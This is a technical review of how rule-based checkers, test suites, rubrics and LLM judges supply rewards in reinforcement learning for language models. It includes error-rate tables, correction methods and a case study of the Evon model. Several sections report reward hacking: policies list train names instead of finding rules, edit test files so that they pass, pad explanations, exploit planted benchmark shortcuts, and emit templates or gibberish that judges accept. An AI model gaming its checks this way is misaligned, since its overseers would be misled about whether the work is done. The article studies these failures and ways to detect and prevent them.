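If the stored solution to a geometry problem is π/4, then 45° is also correct, but a program that subtracts 45 from π/4 doesn't get zero and rejects the answer. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, found this case when they tested three widely used checkers. GPT-4o labeled answers to questions from four mathematics datasets and one general science dataset as right or wrong, and two people who rechecked 1,000 of its labels almost always agreed. The table shows how many correct answers from a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model each checker rejected.

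| Checker | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | WebInstruct (science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERL | 8% | 14% | 11% | 22% | 65% |
| Qwen-Math | 5% | 6% | 6% | 14% | 42% |
| Hugging Face | 5% | 6% | 5% | 12% | 53% |

VERL's checker mostly compares strings, while the other two interpret formulas. The study's headline figure is that rules reject 14% of correct answers, but this is VERL's average over the four mathematics datasets. The other two checkers average 7% to 8%.

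The rule-based checkers rejected correct answers more often when they came from stronger models. Huang and colleagues attribute this to hard questions that only those models can solve and whose answers the rules often misjudge. A checker that was adequate at the start of training may therefore reject more correct answers as the policy improves.

Higher figures in the literature often measure something different from the table, which gives the share of correct answers that a checker rejects. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis in which more than 38% of the answers that a rule-based checker rejected were correct. If a policy is correct 81% of the time and the checker rejects 14% of its correct answers, about 38% of all rejections are mistakes.

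Test suites reject correct programs too. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 tasks in which a model must fix a reported problem in real software. In February 2026, OpenAI audited 138 tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them (about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark) had tests that reject correct solutions. OpenAI's 2026 audit of SWE-bench Pro, a similar benchmark, also found tests that reject correct code.

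These are benchmarks, not training rewards, so the flawed tests only lower a model's score. In training, the same tests would do more harm. If two of eight programs are correct and the tests reject one of them, GRPO gives the rejected program an advantage of −0.35, the same as the six wrong ones, and makes the model less likely to generate it.

### Wrong answers that pass

About 99% or more of the answers the mathematics checkers accepted were right. But this figure, called precision, depends on how often the policy answers correctly, so a developer can't assume it will be the same for another policy.

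Suppose a checker accepts 5% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of right ones. Here is what it does with 1,000 answers from a strong policy and from a weak one:

| | Policy right 80% of the time | Policy right 2% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 640 | 16 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 10 | 49 |
| Share of rewarded answers that are wrong | 1.5% | 75% |

Both columns use the same checker. On problems that the policy almost never solves, three quarters of the rewards go to wrong answers, because there are far more wrong answers to misjudge.

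For code, the usual cause of false accepts is a test suite that covers too few cases. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit by Rajan which found that 28.5% of SWE-bench Verified tasks accept an incorrect fix. The benchmark also rejects some correct fixes.

### When the errors are random

A policy can learn from a checker even if most of the answers it rewards are wrong. Let a be the false-positive rate and b the false-negative rate, and suppose the errors are random. A wrong answer then earns 1 with probability a, so its expected reward is a. A right answer earns 1 unless the checker rejects it, so its expected reward is 1 − b. With the true reward at 0 or 1, one formula covers both cases:

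expected reward = a + (1 − a − b) × true reward

The constant term a is the same for every answer, so it cancels when GRPO subtracts the group mean. This leaves the true reward multiplied by 1 − a − b. Right answers still earn more on average as long as a + b is below 1. With a at 5% and b at 20%, a right answer earns 0.80 on average and a wrong one earns 0.05.

The 49 wrong answers in the right-hand column were drawn at random from 980, so the mistakes they reinforce mostly average out over a long run, as random variation in a judge's verdicts does.

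Still, learning may be slow. Only 15% of groups of eight answers contain a right one, but 42% contain at least one that the checker rewards, so most updates reinforce mistakes. Shen, Shen and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Mitigating Think-Answer Mismatch in LLM Reasoning Through Noise-Aware Advantage Reweighting* that one wrongly accepted answer distorts advantages up to 60% more in a lopsided group than in a balanced one.

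Experiments differ on how much random error GRPO tolerates. When Shen and colleagues reversed 10% of the rewards at random, training slowed, and at 20% it made no real progress in 100 steps. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) cites work in which RLVR was robust to error rates of up to 20%. These results may be compatible, because 100 steps are too few to distinguish slow learning from none. According to Arunkumar and colleagues, Mitsuhashi and others found that random false negatives did more damage than random false positives on grade-school problems.

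### Correcting for known error rates

If a developer knows a and b, the formula can be turned around. Cai and colleagues call this the backward correction:

corrected reward = (observed reward − a) / (1 − a − b)

In the example, a pass now counts as 0.95 / 0.75, or 1.27, and a fail as −0.05 / 0.75, or −0.07. A right answer passes 80% of the time, so its average reward is 0.8 × 1.27 − 0.2 × 0.07, or 1. A wrong answer's average reward is 0. The correction gives the true reward on average, though not for any single answer.

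In GRPO, the correction would have no effect if applied to the rewards before they are normalized, because subtracting the group mean and dividing by the standard deviation removes any shift and rescaling. In a group with one pass in eight, the passing answer would still get an advantage of 2.47 and each failing answer −0.35. Cai and colleagues instead weight each answer in the update by its corrected reward.

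Their second method, the forward correction, needs only the false-negative rate, b. It gives every passed answer the weight b and every failed answer the weight b − 1, here 0.2 and −0.8. Right answers then have an average weight of 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8, or 0, and wrong answers have an average weight of 0.05 × 0.2 − 0.95 × 0.8, or −0.75. On average, the update lowers the probability of wrong answers, which raises the probability of right ones because the probabilities must add up to 1. The forward correction also avoids dividing by 1 − a − b, which magnifies noise when the error rates are high.

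To estimate b during training, they send a random sample of the rejected answers to a small LLM verifier. Suppose a checker accepts 600 answers and rejects 400. The verifier checks 40 of the rejected answers and finds 8 correct. That suggests 80 false rejections among the 400, so b is about 80 / 680, or 12%. The estimate assumes that the accepted answers are all correct and that the LLM verifier makes no mistakes.

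The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks after training with different rewards. "Appeals" means that the LLM verifier can overturn rejections.

| Model | LLM judge only | Rules only | Rules and appeals | Rules, appeals and forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 27.0% | 31.6% | 30.1% | 33.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 49.6% | 50.8% | 51.2% | 53.2% |
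| Llama 3.2 3B | 8.7% | 15.9% | 14.1% | 17.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 29.6% | 41.1% | 39.3% | 43.1% |

Rules beat the LLM judge with every model, despite their false rejections. The correction added about two more points. Appeals without the correction did worse than plain rules in three of the four cases, perhaps because a small verifier also overturns justified rejections.

Shen and colleagues' remedy is to give less weight to groups in which nearly all answers pass or nearly all fail. They assume that a fixed share p of rewards is wrong, and they shrink a group's advantages more when its observed rewards are less likely to match the true ones. With p at 10%, a group with four passes in eight gets a weight of 0.8 and a group with one pass gets 0.42. With p at 15%, the group with one pass gets 0, because the assumed errors alone would produce more than one pass in eight. Accuracy rose by 2.2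 to 2.5 points over Dr. GRPO on three models. The drawback is that the policy learns less, or nothing, from a rare success on a hard problem.

### Errors that follow a pattern

The formula assumes that every wrong answer has the same chance of passing. Suppose instead that the checker makes no random errors on wrong answers but always accepts one particular kind, which accounts for 5% of them. The overall false-positive rate is still 5%, and the table for the weak policy would be the same. But that kind of wrong answer earns 1 every time, while right answers earn only 0.80 on average. Training will therefore make it more common, which raises the false-positive rate.

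Unlike the rate of random errors, the rate of patterned errors depends on what the policy writes, so a measurement made before training can be badly out of date a hundred steps later. The exposure formula for LLM judges captures the same risk at the start of training.

Wrongly rejecting correct answers can do less harm when the rejections follow a pattern. If a checker rejects every angle given in degrees, a policy that sometimes writes radians will learn to always use them, which does no harm. The policy cannot adapt this way if the checker rejects every form in which it can write the correct answer.

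Arunkumar and colleagues cite an experiment by Egashira and others that added systematic errors to an arithmetic checker. The errors delayed some training runs and made others collapse, and the overall error rate did not predict which would happen. Cai and colleagues simulated a checker that accepted 20% of wrong answers. It rejected 5% of right answers in ordinary formats and 45% in riskier ones, such as decimals. Training with this checker lowered a small Qwen model's average accuracy from 20.3% to 17.6%. Even in the risky formats, right answers received more reward than wrong ones (0.55 against 0.20), so rewarding right answers more does not guarantee that training will improve accuracy.

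The same model reached 31.2% with the backward correction and 31.9% with the forward correction, although both corrections assume constant error rates. It isn't clear how much of this recovery comes from the corrections themselves, since they also bypass GRPO's normalization.

### Policies that game the program

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, gave models 1,000 logic puzzles. Each puzzle describes some trains labeled eastbound or westbound, and the model has to find a rule that explains the labels, such as "trains with a red car go east". The usual checker tests the proposed rule on those same trains, so a model can pass by naming the eastbound trains one by one, without finding any rule.

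To detect such answers, Helff and colleagues checked every answer again after renaming all the trains and cars, which breaks a list of names but not a real rule. On the 250 hardest puzzles, GPT-5 nano truly solved 3%, and another 184 of its answers passed only the first check. Without the second check, its accuracy would have appeared to be about 77%. GPT-5 took the shortcut on four of the 1,000 puzzles. GPT-5 mini never took it at its lowest reasoning setting but did more than 80 times at its highest.

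No model without RLVR training took the shortcut, and Helff and colleagues conclude that the shortcut is specific to RLVR. That comparison is weak evidence because they had to presume how OpenAI trained its models, and because two of the three Olmo models, which certainly had RLVR, never took the shortcut.

Their training experiment is better evidence. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model for about 500 steps, one with the usual checker and one with the renaming check. In the copy trained with the usual checker, the rewards from both checks rose together until about step 250. After that, the usual reward kept climbing while the reward under renaming leveled off, and by the end they were about 3.5 points apart on a scale of 10. No gap appeared in the copy trained with the renaming check. The experiment covers one model and one kind of puzzle.

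A policy can also interfere with the check itself. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces an environment in which the policy has to combine given numbers to reach a target and can edit both the problem file and the test file. The policy earns the training reward if the test passes. A separate calculation, which the policy never sees, records whether the arithmetic is right.

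Khalifa and colleagues trained eight models directly with reinforcement learning, and only two learned to cheat. The others got better at the arithmetic. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on about 15,600 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini, 1.2% of which involved cheating, before applying reinforcement learning. This time most of the larger models learned to cheat, though an 8-billion-parameter Llama model did not. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model ended up cheating on 96% of problems.

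The cheating examples remained after a standard quality filter that kept only solutions that passed their test. Such a filter removes honest failures and keeps every successful cheat, so it slightly raises the share of cheating in the data. The cheating also carried over to ordinary programming tasks outside the environment.

Arunkumar and colleagues studied a milder form of gaming, in which the policy does not tamper with the checker. A program applied access rules that allow or block an AI agent's action, and a 4-billion-parameter policy had to explain each decision by naming the features of the situation that caused it. Because only 124,416 situations are possible, a program could calculate exactly which features mattered.

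They trained the policy on that exact score and on substitutes that took less compute. One substitute checked only whether the named features were enough to settle the decision. It didn't penalize extra features, so the policy padded its explanations, in one case citing eight features where three were enough. The substitute reward reached 0.940, while the exact score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training on the exact score raised it to 0.871. The substitute did harm in all ten replication runs, clearly in seven, but the amount of harm varied too much to predict.

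These explanations were not unusually long or short, so a length limit would not have caught the padding. In the same experiment, a reward that used an LLM to extract the named features did no harm, because it still ranked the explanations in roughly the right order.

Models also game program-computed scores outside training. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) asked seven AI agents to build prediction models and planted a shortcut in the data that raised the public test score but was useless on hidden data. LLM judges, which could see the hidden scores, classified 57.1% of the runs as cheating. A warning against such shortcuts reduced the rate by only 6.2 percentage points. These tests show how easily a public score can mislead, but they don't show that RLVR caused the behavior.

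METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, had the same difficulty in June 2026. It measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. Its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored cheating.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

An answer matcher ignores the reasoning, so a policy that guesses on yes-or-no questions earns the reward half the time. Shen and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which 3.5% to 51.8% of the correct answers by Qwen and Llama models came with reasoning errors, depending on the benchmark. Those models are old, so the range mainly shows how much the problem varies between tasks.

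If the developer only wants correct final answers on similar problems, flawed reasoning may do little damage. It matters more when people rely on the explanation, or when a method that happens to work on the training problems fails elsewhere. Shen and colleagues treat correct answers reached through flawed reasoning as random errors, which is doubtful because a policy can repeat a faulty method that produces correct answers.

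A check on the outcome can also stop providing a training signal when the policy nearly always passes it. One of Arunkumar and colleagues' substitute rewards checked only whether the policy named the right decision, allow or block. It nearly always did, so in 137 of 150 steps every answer in the group earned the same reward. The policy's explanations were about as good after training (0.714) as before (0.731).

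The obvious remedy is to check the reasoning steps. The exact score for explanations did this successfully, and proof checkers such as Lean do it for formal proofs. Both work only where a program can decide whether each step is valid. For ordinary prose, the step checker is usually another learned model, with the same weaknesses as an LLM judge. Checks on reasons can also fail, since the rule that rewarded the padded explanations checked the reasons as well as the outcome.

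### Hidden tests and better rules

Tests that the policy cannot read or edit would prevent the cheating in Countdown-Code, and more varied tests catch programs that work only on the visible cases. But hidden tests still cover only a sample of inputs. If they also determine the reward, the policy learns from the results without ever seeing the tests. Developers therefore need a separate set of tests that they use only for monitoring.

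Renaming works like an extra hidden test and takes almost no effort. But it catches only answers that depend on the names, and it can be used only on tasks where changing the names doesn't affect the solution.

A developer can also test the checker for weaknesses before training. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes fuzzing the checker, which means feeding it many odd inputs to find defects. These include running only the visible tests, or accepting a program's printed output as proof that it works. Arunkumar and colleagues measured how often each of their rewards ranked the worse of two explanations higher. The rate was 21% for the reward that led to padding and 50%, no better than chance, for the reward that scored only the decision. Such audits need known good and bad answers, and they miss any weakness that nobody thought to include.

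*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proves that even the complete record of a training run does not help to detect wrongly accepted answers, because they receive a reward of 1, just as correct answers do. Its proposed correction requires someone to check a sample of answers for actual correctness, and the reported tests used simple decision problems.

In mathematics, better equivalence rules reduce false rejections. On Skywork-OR1, the Hugging Face checker rejected 12% of correct answers, while VERL's rejected 22%. But each rule covers only one kind of difference, and matching "3 hours" with "180 minutes" requires some understanding of the question. Looser rules also risk accepting more wrong answers.

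### A model as second opinion

Huang and colleagues combined rules with a model-based verifier that checks only the answers the rules reject, so the model cannot overturn a correct answer that the rules have accepted. The table shows the best results from training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with different rewards. The first two columns are averages over six mathematics benchmarks, and the last is accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

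| Reward | Trained on DeepScaleR | Trained on Skywork-OR1 | Trained on WebInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 55.0% | 58.7% | 41.4% |
| Rules, then general-verifier | 57.0% | 60.6% | 45.0% |
| Rules, then Huang and colleagues' own verifier | 55.6% | 55.5% | 35.9% |

The second opinion helped most on science questions, where the rules reject about half of the correct answers. An untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model did even better than general-verifier on DeepScaleR (57.3%), but took 25.7% more training time. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) likewise reports that a strong model-based verifier matters much more when answers are hard to check by rule.

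Huang and colleagues fine-tuned the verifier in the last row from that same 1.5-billion-parameter model, and it was more accurate on a fixed test set. But after about 450 training steps on DeepScaleR, the policy began producing meaningless text that the verifier accepted, and the reward rose sharply while accuracy collapsed. On science questions, even the best result was slightly below the model's 36.4% before training.

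Running the rules first does not prevent this. They correctly reject the meaningless text, but every answer they reject goes to the model, so the combined checker accepts anything that either part accepts. A developer who adds a model verifier therefore needs one that is hard to fool. In Huang and colleagues' tests, xVerify, which gives a verdict without writing out its reasoning, was much harder to fool than verifiers that reason first. When they used its 3-billion-parameter version in training, its rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's verdicts throughout.

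The opposite arrangement, in which a model can reject answers that the rules accept, addresses false accepts. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) describes systems that use a reward model or an LLM judge to test whether an answer fulfills the purpose of an instruction as well as its literal terms. These checks use extra memory and compute during training and bring back the biases that the rules were meant to avoid.

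*Right in the Right Way* (2026) adds a learned reward for resembling demonstrations of good work. In Countdown-Code, this nearly matched training on the true reward and almost eliminated cheating, even though 10% of the demonstrations contained cheating. The method works only when the demonstrations mostly show the desired behavior, and the paper doesn't claim that it will always prevent reward hacking.

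## Rewards for tasks that no program can check

A symbolic checker cannot compare a condolence letter to a single right answer, because many different letters would be acceptable. The same is true of medical advice and summaries of a research field. A program can check a dose or a date in them, but an answer whose facts are all correct is still bad if it leaves out the fact that matters to the person asking.

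One request can also combine requirements that a program can check with some that it can't. *TinyJudge* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of output length, which a program can check, and tone, which developers leave to an LLM judge.

The usual substitutes for a checker therefore still rely on a judge. Developers try to limit its errors by asking it narrower questions, training it on cases with known answers, or combining it with checks that a program can run.

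### Rubric rewards step by step

A rubric reward comes from a list of criteria that a judge marks one by one:

1. An expert or a language model writes criteria for a prompt and gives each one a weight. Undesirable features get negative weights.
2. The policy writes a group of answers.
3. The judge decides for each answer and each criterion whether the answer meets it.
4. A program adds up the weights of the criteria met and divides by the sum of the positive weights.
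5. GRPO turns the results into advantages as usual.

Suppose a parent asks whether melatonin is safe for a ten-year-old who sleeps badly. An invented rubric might look like this:

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advises talking to a doctor first | 5 | met | not met |
| Mentions other causes of bad sleep | 3 | not met | met |
| Uses clear language | 2 | met | met |
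| Gives a dose without any caution | −4 | not met | met |
| Reward | | 7 / 10 = 0.7 | 1 / 10 = 0.1 |

A judge still decides every mark in the table, and only the addition follows fixed rules. But the judge answers narrower questions than "How good is this answer?", and a developer can see why A scored higher.

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared rubric-based rewards with simple Likert scoring, in which a judge rates the answer on a fixed scale. Its best method improved results on HealthBench-1k, a medical test, by up to 28% in relative terms (equivalent to a rise from 0.25 to 0.32). It also matched or beat rewards derived from expert-written reference answers. But HealthBench also scores answers against rubrics, so it measures much the same skill as the training rewards. Rubrics also don't make up for a weak judge, since Meta's non-reasoning judge failed even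 with grading criteria.

### How the judge's format affects the signal

A developer who uses a rubric has to decide whether the judge gives a true-or-false verdict or a rating, whether it writes its explanation before or after the verdict, and how many criteria it marks per call. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (September 2026) varied these choices one at a time. Two judges, with 3 and 20 billion parameters, supplied the rewards for training two small policies on medical and scientific questions, and a stronger model scored the results on four test sets, which gives 16 comparisons for each choice.

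Ratings from 0 to 10 led to better policies than true-or-false verdicts in 10 of the 16 comparisons, and in seven of the eight with the larger judge. Ratings also produced fewer ties between answers, but the larger judge agreed less with three stronger models when it gave ratings than when it gave true-or-false verdicts. Judges that gave the verdict before the explanation did best in 12 of 16 settings, possibly because a weak judge that starts with a mistaken explanation then makes its verdict match it. Many of these differences are small, and some are no larger than the variation between repeated runs.

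The format also affected how many groups taught the policy nothing because every answer earned the same reward. This share ranged from 2.6% to 38.8% in the reported settings. The two largest contrasts both involve Qwen3-1.7B as the policy:

| Questions and judge | Format | Groups with no signal | Score on held-out questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science, 3B judge | one criterion per call | 2.6% | 51.6% |
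| Science, 3B judge | all criteria in one call | 33.8% | 49.4% |
| Medicine, 20B judge | explanation, then verdict | 6.2% | 32.1% |
| Medicine, 20B judge | verdict only | 38.8% | 32.3% |

In medicine, six times as many groups were tied, yet the policy was just as good. Tied groups waste compute, but the remaining groups can still be enough to train the policy.

Marking all criteria in one call means that eight answers and ten criteria take eight calls instead of 80. But it led to a better policy in only six of the 16 comparisons, and it made the smaller judge more lenient wherever a criterion appeared in the list.

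### Policies that learn the rubric

A policy can learn to satisfy a rubric without writing better answers. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured this at the data company Scale AI in *Rubric Dropout*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, they tested the model on the held-out HealthBench-Hard, and both GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked its answers. Claude costs about 20 times as much as GPT-4o-mini, which made it too expensive to use on every training answer.

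Both scores rose until about step 240. Claude's score then declined from its peak of 31.2%, while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising to 72%. The gap grew from 29 to as much as 44 points. In a second experiment with science questions, Claude's score dropped from 67.5% to about 46% by step 600.

The late answers were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, and all the late science answers reached the length limit. Many rubrics share generic criteria such as "well-organized", so a layout that satisfies the judge on one prompt earns a reward on many others.

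Claude's scores are not ground truth, but constant strictness would only lower its curve, not make it turn downward. A bias that grew as the policy's style changed could cause the downturn, but Yang and colleagues consider this unlikely because the answers visibly turned into templates.

Their remedy, published in August 2026, leaves out a random part of each rubric at every training step. In the melatonin example, one step might ignore "uses clear language", so a tidy layout would earn nothing at that step. The program scores all answers in a group on the same shortened rubric. Otherwise, one answer could win only because the program skipped the criterion it failed. The judge still marks every criterion and the program ignores some of the marks, so the method needs no extra judge calls.

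Dropping criteria at random makes rewards noisier for answers that depend on a single criterion. Suppose one answer leads its group by 4 points because it alone meets a criterion with a weight of 4, and another leads its group by 4 because it alone meets four criteria with a weight of 1 each. If the program drops each criterion independently with a probability of 50%, both leads average 2 points. But the first lead is either 4 or 0, with a standard deviation of 2, while the second has a standard deviation of 1.

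Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not an established mechanism. Their caution is justified, because this kind of noise should mostly average out over a long run.

The table shows Claude's average scores between steps 400 and 600.

| Policy | Medicine, full rubric | 30% dropped | 50% dropped | Science, full rubric | 30% dropped | 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 28.2% | 29.2% | 30.1% | 50.4% | 56.8% | 57.4% |
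| 4B | 23.2% | 23.9% | 26.2% | 41.6% | 47.0% | 43.7% |
| 1.7B | 16.3% | 18.0% | 16.3% | 34.4% | 36.8% | 37.8% |

Dropout slows the decline but doesn't stop it. On science, the 8B policy fell 21.5 points from its peak with the full rubric and 16.4 points with half of it dropped. The peaks were about equally high with and without dropout, and all were higher than the late averages. A developer who can occasionally check the policy with a stronger judge would therefore do better to stop training at the peak. Dropout is more useful to someone who can't tell when the peak has passed.

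Two variations suggest why the choice of criteria matters. If a rubric states the same requirement twice, dropping each criterion independently with 50% probability removes both copies only a quarter of the time. Dropping similar criteria together removes both half the time, and this improved Claude's scores further. POW3R, which puts more weight on the criteria that best separate the answers, averaged 27.0% on medicine, below the ordinary full rubric. Those criteria may also be the ones the policy is learning to exploit.

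### A rule judged alone and in a list

The smaller judge's leniency with long lists is part of a wider pattern. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026), Liao, Nadeem and colleagues studied it at Princeton. They tested six recent judges on 500 conversations, using 57 rules they had simplified from the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. Each judge assessed every rule separately and then all 57 in one call.

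Depending on the judge, between 65% and 79% of the rules got significantly different verdicts when judged alone than when judged as part of the full list. In nearly all of these cases, the judge reported fewer violations when it saw the full list. In a blog post of December 2026, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues describe an answer that calls melatonin generally safe for ten-year-olds, suggests trying it for a few weeks and doesn't mention a doctor. Claude Haiku 5.5 found that the answer broke the rule against regulated advice when it judged that rule alone, but found no violations when it judged the full list.

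Liao and colleagues call a judgment inconsistent if the verdict on the whole list of rules differs from the strictest verdict on any single rule. The share of inconsistent judgments rose from roughly 10–30% with two rules to 40–80% with all 57.

Some of that rise may come from false alarms accumulating over many calls. If a judge wrongly reports a violation in 2% of its single-rule verdicts, and these errors are independent, 57 separate calls will produce at least one false alarm in 68% of conversations (1 − 0.98⁵⁷). The study has no correct labels, so it can't show which verdicts are right. Several of the largest shifts were for style rules such as "Be creative", and a judge that sees only this rule may fault a plain answer even when the question calls for one. The result is harder to dismiss for a rule against pursuing objectives that nobody gave the model, because all six judges were less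 likely to report violations of it when it was part of the list.

GRPO scores each answer relative to the average reward of its group, so leniency that raises every answer's reward equally has no effect. But if the judge doesn't penalize a violation, an answer that breaks the rule gets as much reward as one that follows it, and training on that prompt no longer teaches the policy to follow the rule.

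Judging rules separately avoids the problem but multiplies the number of calls. Liao and colleagues therefore tried three other remedies:

- **Prompting.** Forcing the judge to give a verdict on every rule before the overall verdict made three judges more consistent and two less consistent.
- **Training.** They trained a 31-billion-parameter Gemma model with GRPO, rewarding it when its verdict on the list agreed with its original verdicts on single rules. Inconsistency on new conversations fell from 70.9% to 37.5%.
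- **Rewriting the rules.** An automated procedure added rules about which rule takes precedence. The two best versions made 17.8% and 21.4% of conversations consistent and 4.0% inconsistent.

They did not test whether a more consistent judge trains a better policy.

Average accuracy can hide such failures. *MCJudgeBench* (Lee, 2026) scored judges on each constraint separately and found that a judge with good overall results may still miss the rarer cases, in which an answer meets a constraint only partly or not at all. Reasoning made the judges more accurate but not always more consistent. *Reliable to Expressive* (2026) cites work in which style changes alone shifted safety judges' false-negative rates by up to 24 percentage points.

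### Training the judge on verdicts that a program can check

A program can sometimes check a judge's answer even when it can't check the policy's. For example, no program can compute how good an essay is, but if a developer already knows which of two essays is better, a program can check whether the judge picked that one.

Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *J1*, built a training method at Meta on this idea:

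1. For a general request, a language model writes a distorted version of the request and answers that instead. The result should be worse than an answer to the real request. For a mathematics problem, the worse answer is a wrong solution.
2. The judge sees the better and the worse answer, reasons about them and names one.
3. A program compares the choice with the known label and gives 1 or 0.
4. GRPO updates the judge.

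A stricter reward gives 1 only if the judge is right both times when the two answers are shown in each order. A judge that always picked the answer shown first would earn half of the ordinary rewards but none of the strict ones.

Whitehouse and colleagues trained two Llama models on 22,000 such pairs. The table shows their accuracy before and after training. The last test counts a verdict as correct only if the judge is right in both orders.

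| Test | 8B before | 8B after | 70B before | 70B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human preferences (PPE) | 56.4% | 60.3% | 65.9% | 66.3% |
| Correctness (PPE) | 54.7% | 59.2% | 65.7% | 72.9% |
| Hard pairs (JudgeBench) | 32.3% | 42.0% | 48.6% | 60.0% |

The larger judge became much better at recognizing correct answers but agreed with people's preferences hardly more often than before. The way the pairs were made may explain this. A judge trained on them learns to notice an answer that misses the request or contains a mistake, but learns little about which of two sound essays people would rather read.

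The hard symbolic feedback in this method goes to the judge. The policy still learns from the judge's verdicts, and it can still find answers that the judge overrates.

### What training against a judge did to an Indic model

*A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues, October 2026), a technical report, gives an unusually frank account of what happened to such a policy. It describes Evon v3.3, which the company Gnani.AI built for English and eight Indian languages. The model has about 32 billion parameters, of which 3.3 billion are active for each token.

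The released version learned from four kinds of checkable tasks. Its accuracy on the MATH problems rose from 51.0% to 85.8%, but almost all of the gain came from the model putting its answer in the required box more often. None of the rewards required the model to answer in the user's language. When it had to find an answer in an Indian-language text, the share of its answers in English rose from 8.7% to 91.7%.

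An unreleased version with an added reward for using the right language, and several other changes, largely avoided this problem. Raj and colleagues then trained that version against a judge to cover tasks such as open-ended help.

The judge is a 26-billion-parameter Gemma model trained with GRPO on pairs of answers written by other models. Gemini Flash labeled the better answer in each pair. The judge earned 4 points for ranking a pair correctly, lost points for badly calibrated scores, and got −8 for a verdict that the program couldn't read. It scored 90.8% on RM-Bench, a test of reward models, compared with 87.3% for a judge with 235 billion parameters. Nobody has validated this judge against the preferences of people who speak these languages.

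The policy generated 16 answers to each prompt. Comparing every pair would have taken 120 judge calls, so Raj and colleagues arranged the answers in a ring and compared only neighbors, which took 16 calls. Each answer appeared once in first position and once in second.

After 20 steps, the policy had gained 13.2 points on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, and 8.8 points on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, but it had also lost two useful behaviors.

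When a task asked for a short extract from a text, the policy now put the extract inside a sentence. This lowered F1, which measures overlap with the reference answer, by 24 to 38 points. If the reference is "New Delhi" and the model writes "India has its capital in New Delhi", the answer contains the whole reference, but only two of its seven words match, so F1 falls from 1 to 0.44. A person might not mind the longer answer, but it would be a problem for a program that expects only the name.

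The damage to translation was more serious. When asked to translate into English, the model often copied the source text instead, which reduced the share of outputs in the right script from 98.6% to 24.5%.

### How a length bonus removed the reasoning

The judge received the policy's answers but not the hidden reasoning before them, so its verdicts did not keep the reasoning at a sensible length. Raj and colleagues tried three ways to control that length.

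A bonus for the shortest reasoning in each group of answers reduced the average length of the reasoning from 6,020 characters to zero, while the judge's score improved. Some answer in each group earned the bonus unless all were equally short, so the bonus kept favoring shorter reasoning until none was left. The judge evaluated only what remained, so its score didn't show the problem.

A reward for staying close to a target length also failed. It shortened the reasoning by 60% and lowered the score on the AIME mathematics problems by more than 25 points. The version that was kept subtracts from the reward only when the reasoning exceeds a generous limit, so a policy gains nothing by shortening reasoning that is already within it.

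Raj and colleagues used distillation to restore the lost habits, training the newer model to imitate the token probabilities of a teacher, the model from before the judge training. The newer model wrote answers, and at each token the teacher supplied its own probabilities for the most likely next tokens.

The distillation recovered 81% of the losses on the six damaged tests. The model kept all of its gain on MMLU-Pro and about three quarters of its gains in code and mathematics. None of the distillation prompts involved extraction or translation, so the repair came from the teacher's general behavior. Distillation also changed behavior that had needed no repair. For example, accuracy on grade-school mathematics in Indian languages fell by 4.8 points.

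### Mixing judges and checkers

Raj and colleagues also tried to protect the policy by using the judge on 70% of the prompts and checkers on the other 30%. The checked prompts were mathematics and multiple-choice questions, and each answer received a reward of 1 or 0.

The training program discarded groups in which all answers earned the same reward and drew new ones. If the policy solves a problem with probability p, the chance that 16 answers all pass or all fail is

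p¹⁶ + (1 − p)¹⁶

This is about 0.003% for p = 0.5, but 19% for p = 0.9 and 44% for p = 0.95. About 40% of the checked problems were ones that the policy almost always or almost never solved. The program discarded 35% to 49% of the checked groups. It discarded none of the judge's groups, because the judge had to rank one answer above the other.

That left 15 to 20 of every 30 checked groups alongside 70 judged groups, so the actual mixture was roughly 80% judged and 20% checked. Each step also took 2.27 times as long as with the judge alone. Raj and colleagues stopped the run after 30 steps. They had missed the problem at first because they monitored only the judge's part.

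The failure shows that this selection of problems was wasteful, but not that a working 70:30 mixture would have produced a worse model, because the policy was never trained on the intended mixture. Every judge group survived, but some may have been uninformative. A judge that has to choose will rank even equally good answers, and GRPO can turn that arbitrary preference into a full-sized update.

An earlier change to the language-aware version addresses this by setting a minimum of 0.05 for the standard deviation that GRPO divides by. If one answer in a group of eight scores 0.71 and the rest score 0.70, the update shrinks to about 7% of its usual size.

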